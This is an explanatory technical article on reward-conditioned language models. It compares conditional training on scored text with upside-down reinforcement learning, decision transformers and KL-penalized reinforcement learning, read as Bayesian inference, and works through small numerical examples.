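# Reward-conditioned language models: Bayesian conditioning on a desired score

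## Training on scored data and asking for a good score

A reward-conditioned language model writes text to match a requested score. Its developers label every training text with a score, a number or category for how good the text is, and train the model to predict each text given its score. Afterwards a user puts a high score in front of a prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed high scores in training. The training method is the same as for any other language model, except that the data include scores. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, have used the same idea for video games and simulated robots, and they developed many of the techniques in their own algorithms.

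### Text with its score in front

An ordinary language model learns from unlabelled text by predicting it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If a text $x$ consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the chain rule of probability splits its probability into one prediction per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the network to make the texts in the corpus as probable as possible. If this succeeds, the network has in effect learned the base distribution $p(x)$, which gives the probability of each text when nobody has requested a score. Training doesn't favor good texts over bad ones, so if a tenth of the Python files in the corpus have bugs, and a model matched the corpus perfectly, a tenth of the Python files it wrote would have bugs too.

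Such a model does pick up on quality, though, because quality helps prediction. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the mechanism with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer from the text so far which of the two it is looking at, and a few Reddit-like sentences can tip it into continuing in the style of Reddit. A score $s$ can stand where they put the source. With $x_{<t}$ for the text before token $t$,

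$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s)\; p(s \mid x_{<t})$$

The last factor is a guess at the score. A sloppy opening pulls the guess towards low scores, and the continuation goes with it.

Conditional training means putting the actual score in front of each text and then training exactly as before. Because the model can read the score, the formula no longer includes a guess about it, and the model learns $p(x \mid s)$, the distribution of texts that have score $s$. When someone uses the model, they put the score they want where the actual score was in training. The score can be a number written in digits or a control token, which is a special symbol that stands for a score category. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used two control tokens, one for sentences or lines of code that reached a threshold score and one for the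 rest.

People can supply the scores themselves, as they do with star ratings, and for some properties a program will do, such as a checker that counts style violations in code. For the vaguer matter of which answer people would prefer, developers usually train a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. People look at two completions of the same prompt and pick the better one. A language model with a small extra layer then outputs a single number $r$ for each completion, and training fits these numbers to the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

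$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

If two completions have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either one, and if the scores differ by 2, people should pick the higher-scoring completion about 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every $r$ changes none of these predictions, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other texts. The scale also has no maximum. Some reward models instead predict the probability that an answer is correct, so their scores cannot exceed 1. This difference matters to anyone requesting a better text than any in the corpus, because they can always enter a higher score on the open-ended scale but cannot go above 1 on the probability scale.

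Reward models are usually used in a loop where the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Conditional training uses the scores only as labels, and it can run entirely on existing text.

### Policies, episodes and returns

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The thermostat is the agent, which observes a state (the room's temperature), takes an action (heater on or off) and receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the total reward in an episode. If an episode lasts a day and the thermostat acts once an hour, the return is a whole number from 0 to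 24.

A reinforcement learning agent normally learns by trial and error, so a thermostat learning this way would leave the house cold on some nights. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent learns only from a fixed dataset but is still judged by the reward it collects once deployed. For a thermostat, the dataset might be a year of logs from an old one with a loose wire. Imitating all the logs would reproduce the effects of the loose wire. Imitating only the best days would help, but would discard most of the data.

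Return-conditioned supervised learning uses the whole year of data. Supervised learning means training on inputs paired with correct outputs. Here, the input is the state together with the return that followed in that episode, and the output is the action the old thermostat took. After training, the user requests a high return.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn to predict how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) makes the reward an input instead. The network receives the current observation and a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time", and outputs an action or a probability for each action.

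Two procedures run side by side. The learning procedure takes every pair of time steps in the agent's history, an earlier step $k$ and a later step $j$, and computes the total reward and the time elapsed between them. Those two numbers form a command that the agent fulfilled, so the procedure trains the network to output the action taken at step $k$ in response to that command. A run with low reward is therefore a correct example of how to obey a command for low reward. A history of $t$ steps contains $t(t+1)/2$ such pairs, so a single trial of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million training examples.

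The acting procedure chooses actions with the latest copy of the network, sometimes with random changes for exploration, and sends the new experience back to the learner. It also has to choose a command, for which Schmidhuber suggests a known upper bound on the achievable reward or, if none is known, twice the highest total the agent has achieved, with a positive constant as a floor. So the first version of the method already requested returns far beyond the data. The hope was that a network that had learned how actions vary with reward and time might extrapolate to more reward in less time.

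Schmidhuber also describes a command for "more than" a given reward. The learner takes a stretch of history that earned some total, writes half, three quarters or seven eighths of that total into the command, and switches on an extra input that marks the number as a lower limit. When acting, the agent receives the highest return so far as its command, with that input switched on. This is a neater way to ask for improvement, since the network has seen many cases of beating a stated number, but it has never seen a case of beating the record. With positive rewards, every limit in the training examples is below a return that the agent actually reached, so the record is higher than all of those limits.

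Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm and gave an exact definition of what the network learns. Their behaviour function is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, given that the agent collects a desired return $d^r$ over a desired horizon of $d^h$ steps. With few enough states and actions one can get it by counting:

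$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

The denominator is the number of stretches in the data that start in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$. The numerator is the number of those that begin with action $a$.

They illustrate this with an environment of four states. From the start, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode immediately. The command "2 in one step" therefore corresponds to $a_1$, "1 in one step" to $a_2$, and "1 in two steps" to $a_1$ again, because 2 − 1 = 1. If the command is "3 in one step", no segment of the data matches, and the formula gives 0/0.

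A neural network trained in place of the count never returns 0/0, because it outputs probabilities for any command. Srivastava and colleagues want this because exact matches are rare in any environment of realistic size. In their example, an agent has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went. To make the ball go faster than before, it should hit harder than before. That extrapolation is reasonable if the pattern in the data continues. But the network would also produce an action if commanded to earn 3 in one step in the four-state environment, where no action does that.

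Their algorithm starts with episodes of random actions, then alternates between training and acting. It keeps a fixed number of the best episodes so far in a buffer, which biases learning towards high returns and may leave the agent bad at obeying requests for low ones. To choose new commands, it takes the highest-return episodes in the buffer, sets the desired horizon to their average length, and draws the desired return at random between $M$ and $M + S$, where $M$ is the mean of their returns and $S$ is the standard deviation. After every step, it subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and 1 from the desired horizon.

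When they evaluate the agent, they request $M$. This is much more cautious than requesting twice the training maximum, the highest score or return in the training data. Because $M$ is an average of returns that occurred, it cannot exceed the training maximum. Only the exploratory commands can exceed it.

### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a closely related method at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their central observation is that an episode with a mediocre return perfectly demonstrates how to get that return, even though it does not show how to maximize reward. Their policy $\pi(a \mid s, Z)$ takes $Z$ as an extra input, which is the return from the current step onwards in one variant and the advantage in the other. The advantage is that return minus a separate network's estimate of the expected return from the state.

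In each round, the program draws a target value from a distribution, and the agent acts on that target. The program then relabels every step with the value the agent actually achieved, trains the policy on the relabelled steps, and updates the distribution of targets. A conditional model can easily ignore the requested value, so Kumar and colleagues built the network so that $Z$ multiplies the signals in its intermediate layers.

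They derive the method from an optimization problem: maximize the expected return while keeping the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, below a limit. The two distributions are those of the new policy and of the policy $\mu$ that collected the data. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by $e^{Z/\beta}$, where the constant $\beta$ depends on the limit, and it comes apart into two pieces:

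$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

The left-hand part keeps behaviour at a given return as it was in the data. All of the improvement comes from the right-hand part, which shifts the requests towards higher returns. If $\mu$ never produces some return, then $p_\mu(Z) = 0$ there, and no value of $\beta$ makes it positive. The derivation therefore does not justify requesting returns that the old policy cannot reach. The implemented algorithm is looser, because it draws its targets from a normal distribution, whose upper tail can exceed any return seen so far. It keeps resetting this distribution using a soft maximum of the values seen so far. For evaluation, it requests the mean plus one standard deviation.

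Requesting a higher return than the agent can achieve is fairly harmless in an algorithm of this kind. When the agent falls short, the program records the actual return, so the next round trains on a correct label. The request uses up one episode and may sometimes lead the agent to discover something new.

### The decision transformer

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) gave up that safety net by training offline, on a fixed set of recorded episodes. They used a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT language models, which reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. Each episode becomes a sequence with three tokens per time step: the return-to-go, the state and the action, in that order.

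The return-to-go at a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Chen and colleagues use it instead of the reward at each step because the action should depend on the reward still to come. The network takes the last $K$ time steps as input, which makes $3K$ tokens, and learns to predict each action from the tokens up to and including the state in which the agent took it. They do not train it to predict states or returns. They consider the method of Kumar and colleagues the closest earlier one, with $K$ equal to 1 because it uses the current state and no history.

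In the recorded data, each return-to-go is the total reward the agent went on to receive. When the agent is acting, its future reward is unknown, so the user sets a target instead. The program runs the network to choose an action, takes it, subtracts the reward received from the target, appends the new target and the new state to the sequence, and repeats.

Suppose the best day in the thermostat logs had a return of 20, and the user requests 20. After an hour at the right temperature, the target drops to 19 with 23 hours left. After an hour that is too cold, the target stays the same. The request can still be met after four cold hours, but after a fifth the target exceeds the number of hours remaining, and no thermostat could meet it. The request began at the training maximum, but the model is now conditioned on a combination of target and hour that occurs nowhere in the logs. Srivastava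 and colleagues encountered a related problem, in which negative rewards raised the desired return to levels that the agent could not reach from any state. They capped the desired return during evaluation at an estimate of the achievable maximum.

### The same parts in text

The pieces of a return-conditioned agent line up with those of a language model trained on scored text.

| Reinforcement learning | Language model |
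|---|---|
| Return of an episode | Score of a text |
| Action | Token |
| State | Prompt and the tokens so far |
| Behaviour data (recorded episodes) | Corpus of scored texts |
| Target return | Requested score, often as a control token |

The comparison is weakest on timing. A text typically gets one score when it is complete, and Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on language models often treats the whole completion as a single action for this reason. No reward arrives along the way, so there is nothing to subtract from the target. Chen and colleagues similarly note that methods for controlling text mostly assume a constant class label, while their own target keeps changing. When a language model is given a single score in front of the text, the target stays the same from the first token to the last, so the thermostat's problem of an unreachable target halfway through the day has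 no direct counterpart.

Castillo and colleagues trace the practice of putting labels in front of text back to work from 2017. The best-known precedent, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), came a few months before upside-down reinforcement learning. It trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code, such as a word for the source or genre. Training used the next-token objective with the code $c$ added to the input, so the model learned $p(x \mid c)$. Some codes were web addresses, and users could steer what the model wrote by inventing addresses that had never occurred in the corpus, for instance with a different date. The later model of Castillo and colleagues conditions on a much larger code, made up of 844 features of the coming text and supplied through a channel separate from the text itself.

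*CTRL* included a score among its control codes. Its corpus contained Amazon reviews, and a user could start a review with "Rating: 5.0" or "Rating: 1.0". These ratings apply to the product, so a user who requests 5.0 is requesting a favorable review, which may still be badly written. More generally, a score placed before a text represents whatever accompanied that score in the corpus, which may or may not be the quality the user has in mind.

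### Asking for the best, or for better

What does the model do when a user asks for the best score in its training data, or for a better one?

The corpus contains many texts with a middling score, so the model has many examples to learn from. Only one text may have the highest score, and that score may be due to luck or a scoring error. If a user requests a score above the training maximum, the model has no examples to draw on. It will still write something, but the result depends on how it extrapolates from lower scores. Using only two control tokens, for good and bad, avoids part of this problem because users can't request anything better than "good", but it gives the best text in the corpus the same label as everything else above the threshold. A numerical scale makes finer distinctions but lets users request a score that no training text has, such as "Rating: 6.0".

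If asking for a high score only produces text like the best in the corpus, then conditional training is a convenient way to filter data without discarding any, and its output can be no better than the best text people have already written and scored. Schmidhuber and Kumar et al., however, wanted agents that would generalize to larger returns than those in their experience.

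## What the model learns, and how it compares with KL-penalized reinforcement learning

For scores that are common in the training data, we can work out the exact target of conditional training. A perfectly trained model would sample from the base distribution conditioned on the text getting the requested score. KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which trains for high reward with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, has a slightly different target. The two targets coincide under one condition, and a five-text example shows where they differ.

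### The posterior

Let $q(x \mid s)$ be the probability that the network currently gives to text $x$ after reading score $s$. The training loss on that text is $-\log q(x \mid s)$, the cross-entropy loss, and its average over the corpus splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x \mid s)\right] = \sum_s p(s)\Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

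$H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the texts with score $s$ are, and it does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So the loss is lowest when $q(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)$ for every score in the data. If $p(s) = 0$, the whole term is zero, so the loss does not depend on what the network would write for that score.

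Bayes' rule then relates the learned distribution to the base distribution:

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x)\,p(s \mid x)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prior, $p(s \mid x)$ is the chance that the scorer gives text $x$ the score $s$, and $p(s)$ is how common the score is overall. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes conditional training as a direct approximation of the base distribution updated on the evidence that the text is good.

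Suppose a model can write only five texts, A to E, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. A program gives them scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Because the program always gives the same text the same score, $p(s \mid x)$ is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on a score of 3 therefore sets the probabilities of A, B and C to zero and divides those of D and E by $p(3) = 0.05$, giving 0.80 and 0.20. D is still four times as likely as E, because conditioning keeps the relative probabilities that texts with the same score had in the corpus.

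With human raters, $p(s \mid x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If they mistakenly gave text A a score of 3 one time in a hundred, A would make up 9% of the texts labelled 3, because it is so common to begin with.

### One token at a time

A language model doesn't choose among whole texts, so the posterior has to show up in its next-token probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to a single token gives

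$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times \frac{p(s \mid x_{\le t})}{p(s \mid x_{<t})}$$

The first term is the base probability of the token. The fraction is the factor by which the token changes the chance that the finished text will have score $s$. If a token doubles that chance, the model should write it twice as often as it would if no score were requested. If we multiply these equations over all the tokens in a text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the fractions reduce to $p(s \mid x)/p(s)$, as in the formula for whole texts.

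Suppose texts A and D begin with "The" and the other three begin with "We". The base probability of "The" is 0.54. Of the texts that begin with "The", 0.04/0.54, or 7.4%, score 3, compared with 5% overall. Conditioning on a score of 3 therefore multiplies the probability of "The" by 1.48, raising it to 0.80. The next token decides between A and D. The token that leads to D raises the chance of a 3 from 7.4% to 100%, so conditioning multiplies its probability by 13.5, from 0.074 to 1.

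To get these numbers right, the network has to take into account how the rest of the text is likely to turn out, even though it wasn't trained to output a forecast. If the network can also run without a requested score, the forecast can be recovered by dividing a token's probability with the request by its probability without it. Raising that ratio to a power above 1, called a guidance weight, exaggerates the effect of the request. Sampling with the original ratios reproduces the posterior exactly, because the model chooses every token in the text. A game with dice is harder because the player doesn't choose the rolls.

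### Coarser labels and more frequent ones

Developers often group scores into bins, which gives the network more examples of each label but makes requests less precise. The model then learns a mixture of the posteriors for the scores in each bin, weighted by how common each score is. If scores 2 and 3 share the top bin in the five-text example, a model asked for that bin produces C, D and E with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, so three quarters of its output has a score of 2.

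A threshold works the same way, but with only two bins. If "good" means a score of at least 1, the model never writes text A and writes B 60% of the time. It behaves like the base model with every text that scores below 1 filtered out.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* put a control token in front of every sentence or line of code, which changes the target because the factor for each token then depends only on how the current sentence will turn out, rather than the whole text. For example, the opening "Let me tell you what I think of your cooking." is polite enough to earn the good token, but an insult may well follow it in the corpus. A model trained with one label for the whole text should therefore tend to avoid this opening, while a model trained with sentence labels has no such reason to avoid it and relies on the next control token to keep the next sentence polite.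 The advantage of sentence labels is that each one is right next to the words it describes, which ought to make the pattern easier to learn, and a document with one bad line still provides many good examples.

### What the KL penalty does to the optimum

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) first consider reinforcement learning without a penalty. If one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy writes that text every time. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two better-known problems, poor exploration and faulty rewards. The optimum would be the same even if training sampled every possible text equally often. And even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, people would not want a language model that can write only the single best text. They cite reports of falling fluency and variety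 in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, though they accept that there is a case for wanting only the best output in a task such as translation. The single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can find a better one.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the base distribution. Training then maximizes

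$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of where the maximum lies. Define the tilted distribution, which multiplies each text's base probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

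Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second reaches its best value, zero, only when $q = p_\beta$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. In an intermediate line of that derivation, $\log p_\beta(x)$ equals $\log p(x) + r(x)/\beta$ plus a constant, so each extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when it is 0.25.

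With the scores of the five texts as rewards and $\beta = 1$, the comparison looks like this.

| | Score | Base distribution | Requesting 3 | Tilted, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Text B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.238 |
| Text C | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.323 |
| Text D | 3 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.234 |
| Text E | 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Average score | | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.76 |
| KL divergence from base | | 0 | 3.00 | 0.53 |

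The tilted distribution is a compromise between score and closeness to the base distribution. It still produces the worst text 15% of the time, and its most common text is C, which isn't the best. Requesting 3 gets a much higher score but moves much further from the base distribution. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty cancels the entire reward (3.00 minus 3.00), so requesting 3 does worse on this objective than the unchanged base model, which earns 0.75.

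Lowering $\beta$ brings the two columns closer together. At $\beta = 0.25$, texts D and E have 95% of the probability between them. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probabilities of the other three texts approach 0, while D and E stay in the ratio of 4 to 1 because they have the same reward and the tilt multiplies both by the same number. At exactly 0, the ratio can take any value, since a model that writes only D, only E or any mixture of the two has the same average reward of 3. Dymetman works this out for pass/fail rewards, where the problem is worst because a huge number of texts can tie for the maximum. Without a penalty, every distribution over passing texts maximizes the reward. A positive penalty makes the optimum unique, and as the penalty shrinks to 0, that optimum approaches the base model conditioned on passing, which is the distribution that a conditionally trained model learns for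 the label "pass".

### Reward as evidence

The tilted distribution looks like an application of Bayes' rule, with $p(x)$ as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in the place of a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the better way to understand it. They introduce a yes-or-no variable $O$, for "optimal", and define

$$p(O = 1 \mid x) = e^{r(x)}$$

The reward must never be positive, because the probability $p(O = 1 \mid x) = e^{r(x)}$ would then exceed 1. Bayes' rule gives $p(x \mid O = 1) = p(x)\,e^{r(x)}/Z$, which is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$.

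Subtracting 3 from every score in the example doesn't change the tilted distribution. The definition then describes an inspector who stamps some texts "approved". The inspector always stamps D and E, stamps C with probability $e^{-1}$ (37%), B with probability $e^{-2}$ (14%) and A with probability $e^{-3}$ (5%). About 17% of all texts are stamped. Among these, A to E occur in the proportions 0.146, 0.238, 0.323, 0.234 and 0.059, as in the last column of the table. Conditional training with the stamp as the control token could therefore produce the tilted distribution. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to more evidence. At $\beta = 0.5$, a text needs the approval of two such inspectors working independently.

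Reinforcement learning comes in as a way to approximate this posterior. For any distribution $q$,

$$\log p(O=1) = \log \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{q(x)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1$. It falls short of the left-hand side by exactly the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior, so raising the objective brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference: they adjust a distribution they can sample from until it is as close as possible to one they can't.

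On this view, choosing a target for what the model should write is separate from approximating that target, and a developer can get either wrong. Developers can also approximate the target in other ways. The simplest is to keep sampling from the base model until a text has the desired score, which would take 20 attempts on average for a score of 3 in the example.

Korbak and colleagues also ask whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for language models. They argue that maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while a method that minimizes a KL divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They therefore attribute the good results to the KL term. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty on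 the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of thought. Those models become more accurate but also tend to lose variety, as one would expect from the argument about collapse. Developers evidently find the trade worthwhile for some purposes.

### When the two targets coincide

Conditioning on evidence gives the tilted distribution if and only if the probability of the evidence given the text is proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The inspector meets this condition by construction. A request for an exact score or a threshold doesn't, because its likelihood is 1 for texts that satisfy the request and 0 for the rest.

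*BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) shows how the condition could arise from ordinary preference data. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward $r$ corresponds to a positive "goodness" $g = e^{r/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, and the probability that a person chooses one of two answers is proportional to its goodness. If $g$ is also proportional to the probability that a rater would call the answer good, then the posterior given "good" is the tilted distribution, with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.

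This interpretation depends mostly on that "if". Comparisons between answers measure how often people prefer one answer to another, and it's a further assumption that the same numbers describe how often people would approve of an answer by itself. The strength of the tilt doesn't fit the interpretation either. Fitting the reward model fixes how a gap in reward translates into choices, whereas developers set $\beta$ to whatever works.

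The targets differ most for texts that are very rare and have a very high reward. If the example included a sixth text with a probability of one in a million and a score of 20, a request for a score of 3 would be unaffected. But $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so with $\beta = 1$ the tilted distribution would give the new text a probability of more than 99%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound for strategies rather than single texts. If the best option beats all others by a margin that is large compared with $\beta$, even the exact optimum puts nearly all its probability on that option. The KL penalty therefore prevents collapse when rewards are close together, but not for every reward.

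### A mixture of requests

There is a neater way to see how the two distributions fit together. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a 2022 post about decision transformers, explains in its appendix that one can sample from the tilted distribution with a score-conditioned model. First draw a score at random, with high scores favored exponentially, and then request that score:

$$p_\beta(x) = \sum_s w(s)\, p(x \mid s), \qquad w(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e^{s/\beta}}{Z}$$

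This follows because tilting multiplies the probabilities of all texts with the same score by the same factor, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the relative probabilities of texts with the same score. In the five-text example, the weights for scores 0 to 3 are 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, and splitting the last weight in the ratio 4 to 1 gives the probabilities of D and E. Kumar, Peng and Levine's derivation of reward-conditioned policies has the same two parts, a distribution over scores and a distribution within each score.

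So if a model has learned $p(x \mid s)$ for every score, we can compute the tilted distribution for any value of $\beta$ from it, as long as we also know how common each score is. A decision transformer that also learned to predict rewards can supply those frequencies. The post's author didn't see an obvious way to get them from other kinds of generative model.

The identity holds only if scores depend only on the text. When raters are inconsistent, the mixture multiplies $p(x)$ by the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the scores the text might get. For a given mean score, this average is higher for texts whose scores vary more. With $\beta = 1$, a text that gets 0 from half its raters and 3 from the other half has a multiplier of about 10.5, while a text that everyone scores 2 has a multiplier of 7.4, even though the first text's mean score is only 1.5. Reinforcement learning on the mean score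 would give the first text a multiplier of 4.5 and rank it below the second.

The post distinguishes three meanings of "condition on high reward". A user can request a fixed, satisfactory reward, request a percentile of the rewards seen so far (which makes the agent a kind of quantilizer), or draw the requested reward using the exponential weights above. Its author considers the last much more aggressive than the others and trusts it least, because an action with a very high reward becomes likely even if it almost never appeared in the training data, as happens with the sixth text above.

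The tilted distribution also has a next-token form, which the post credits to Ben Edelman. The base probability of a token gets multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid x_{\le t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid x_{<t}\right]}$$

where the averages run over the ways the base model might finish the text. A request for an exact score uses the chance of that score in the same place. The choice can matter from the very first word. In the five-text example a request for 3 raised the probability of "The" from 0.54 to 0.80, but tilting with $\beta = 1$ lowers it to 0.38. Most texts that begin with "The" are copies of A, the worst one, and the tilt takes them into account while the request for 3 looks only at D.

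*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to commercial language models whose weights the researchers could not train. The method runs several copies of an agent side by side, uses a small separate model to estimate how much more reward each unfinished run will earn, and at intervals drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. If the estimates are right, the result approaches a sample from the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows. In tests on online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method consistently beat prompting alone, and with enough runs it beat agents trained by reinforcement learning. In theory, the estimator should predict the average of the exponentiated reward, but the one used in the paper predicts the plain average, which is easier to learn and did well in the paper's comparison.

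### How far to trust the Bayesian reading

The mathematics doesn't explain why the likelihood should be exponential. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard choice, but if a dialogue system must never swear, they note that one can instead give every text with a swear word a likelihood of 0 and every other text a likelihood of 1. A conditionally trained model learns $p(s \mid x)$ from the scores given to its training texts, so nobody has to choose a likelihood for training, though the user in effect makes that choice when picking a score to request.

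They also list two things that their account leaves unexplained. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and they could not say why. A short calculation goes part of the way. If the rewards of texts from the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then tilting raises the average reward by exactly

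$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta \,\|\, p)}$$

which is such a relationship. But this compares finished optima for different values of $\beta$. It gives no reason why a network halfway through training with one fixed $\beta$ should be anywhere near a tilted distribution.

The other gap is that the account gives little practical help with choosing settings such as $\beta$. Dymetman has since closed some of this gap for pass/fail rewards by solving for the $\beta$ that produces a desired pass rate. To make 90% of outputs pass, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce quite different pass rates for different base models, so specifying the pass rate would be clearer. Requesting "pass" avoids the issue by aiming for a 100% pass rate.

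### Does conditioning keep more variety?

People who prefer conditional training to reinforcement learning often argue that it produces more varied text. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to remove any variation that affects the score, they say, while a conditional model is still trained to reproduce a distribution of human text. Conditional training should therefore work better for anyone who wants to choose among several different continuations.

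The best-known objection concerns text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI released in 2022. Users noticed that its answers were strangely uniform. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 disproportionately often. Many people blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback before learning that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned this model on demonstrations and top-rated samples, which is much closer to conditioning on a high score.

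Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, followed this up in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). Text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, was trained with reinforcement learning and did not fixate on 97. Across a handful of prompts, the researchers found no consistent pattern in which model spread its next-token probabilities most widely. They suggest that the KL penalty may have protected the newer model, since ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to keep a model close to the base distribution.

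This evidence is thin, and critics in the comments rightly objected to the measurements, because a model can have many options for each next word and still produce much the same text every time. One commenter who had generated a lot of poetry with both models reported the reverse of the published result: text-davinci-003 kept writing greeting-card verse regardless of the instructions, while text-davinci-002 changed form and subject easily. The post also mentions OpenAI's GPT-4 report, according to which reinforcement learning made the model's stated probabilities less accurate.

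Text-davinci-002 is also doubtful evidence about conditional training. OpenAI's fine-tuning left out the lower-scored texts, and if some of the highly rated examples came from models that were already repetitive, a model that imitated them faithfully would be repetitive too. Still, the objection does show that imitating highly rated text does not guarantee variety.

In theory, conditional training and KL-penalized reinforcement learning differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimize. Conditional training minimizes the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which is large if the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$, which is large if the model often produces something the target rarely does. If the network could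 represent the target perfectly, both methods would learn the same distribution. Real networks can't, so minimizing the forward divergence tends to spread the model's probability over everything in the target, including mistakes, while minimizing the reverse divergence lets the model concentrate on a few safe outputs.

Dymetman gives a small example of this. The texts are sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence passes if its last symbol equals its first. The network's only input is the previous symbol, so it no longer has access to the first symbol when it generates the last. The base model passes 35% of the time. KL-penalized reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ raises the pass rate to nearly 100%, but only by limiting the output to a few of the nine passing sequences. Training in the forward direction towards the base model conditioned on passing keeps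 the variety but reaches a pass rate of just 39%.

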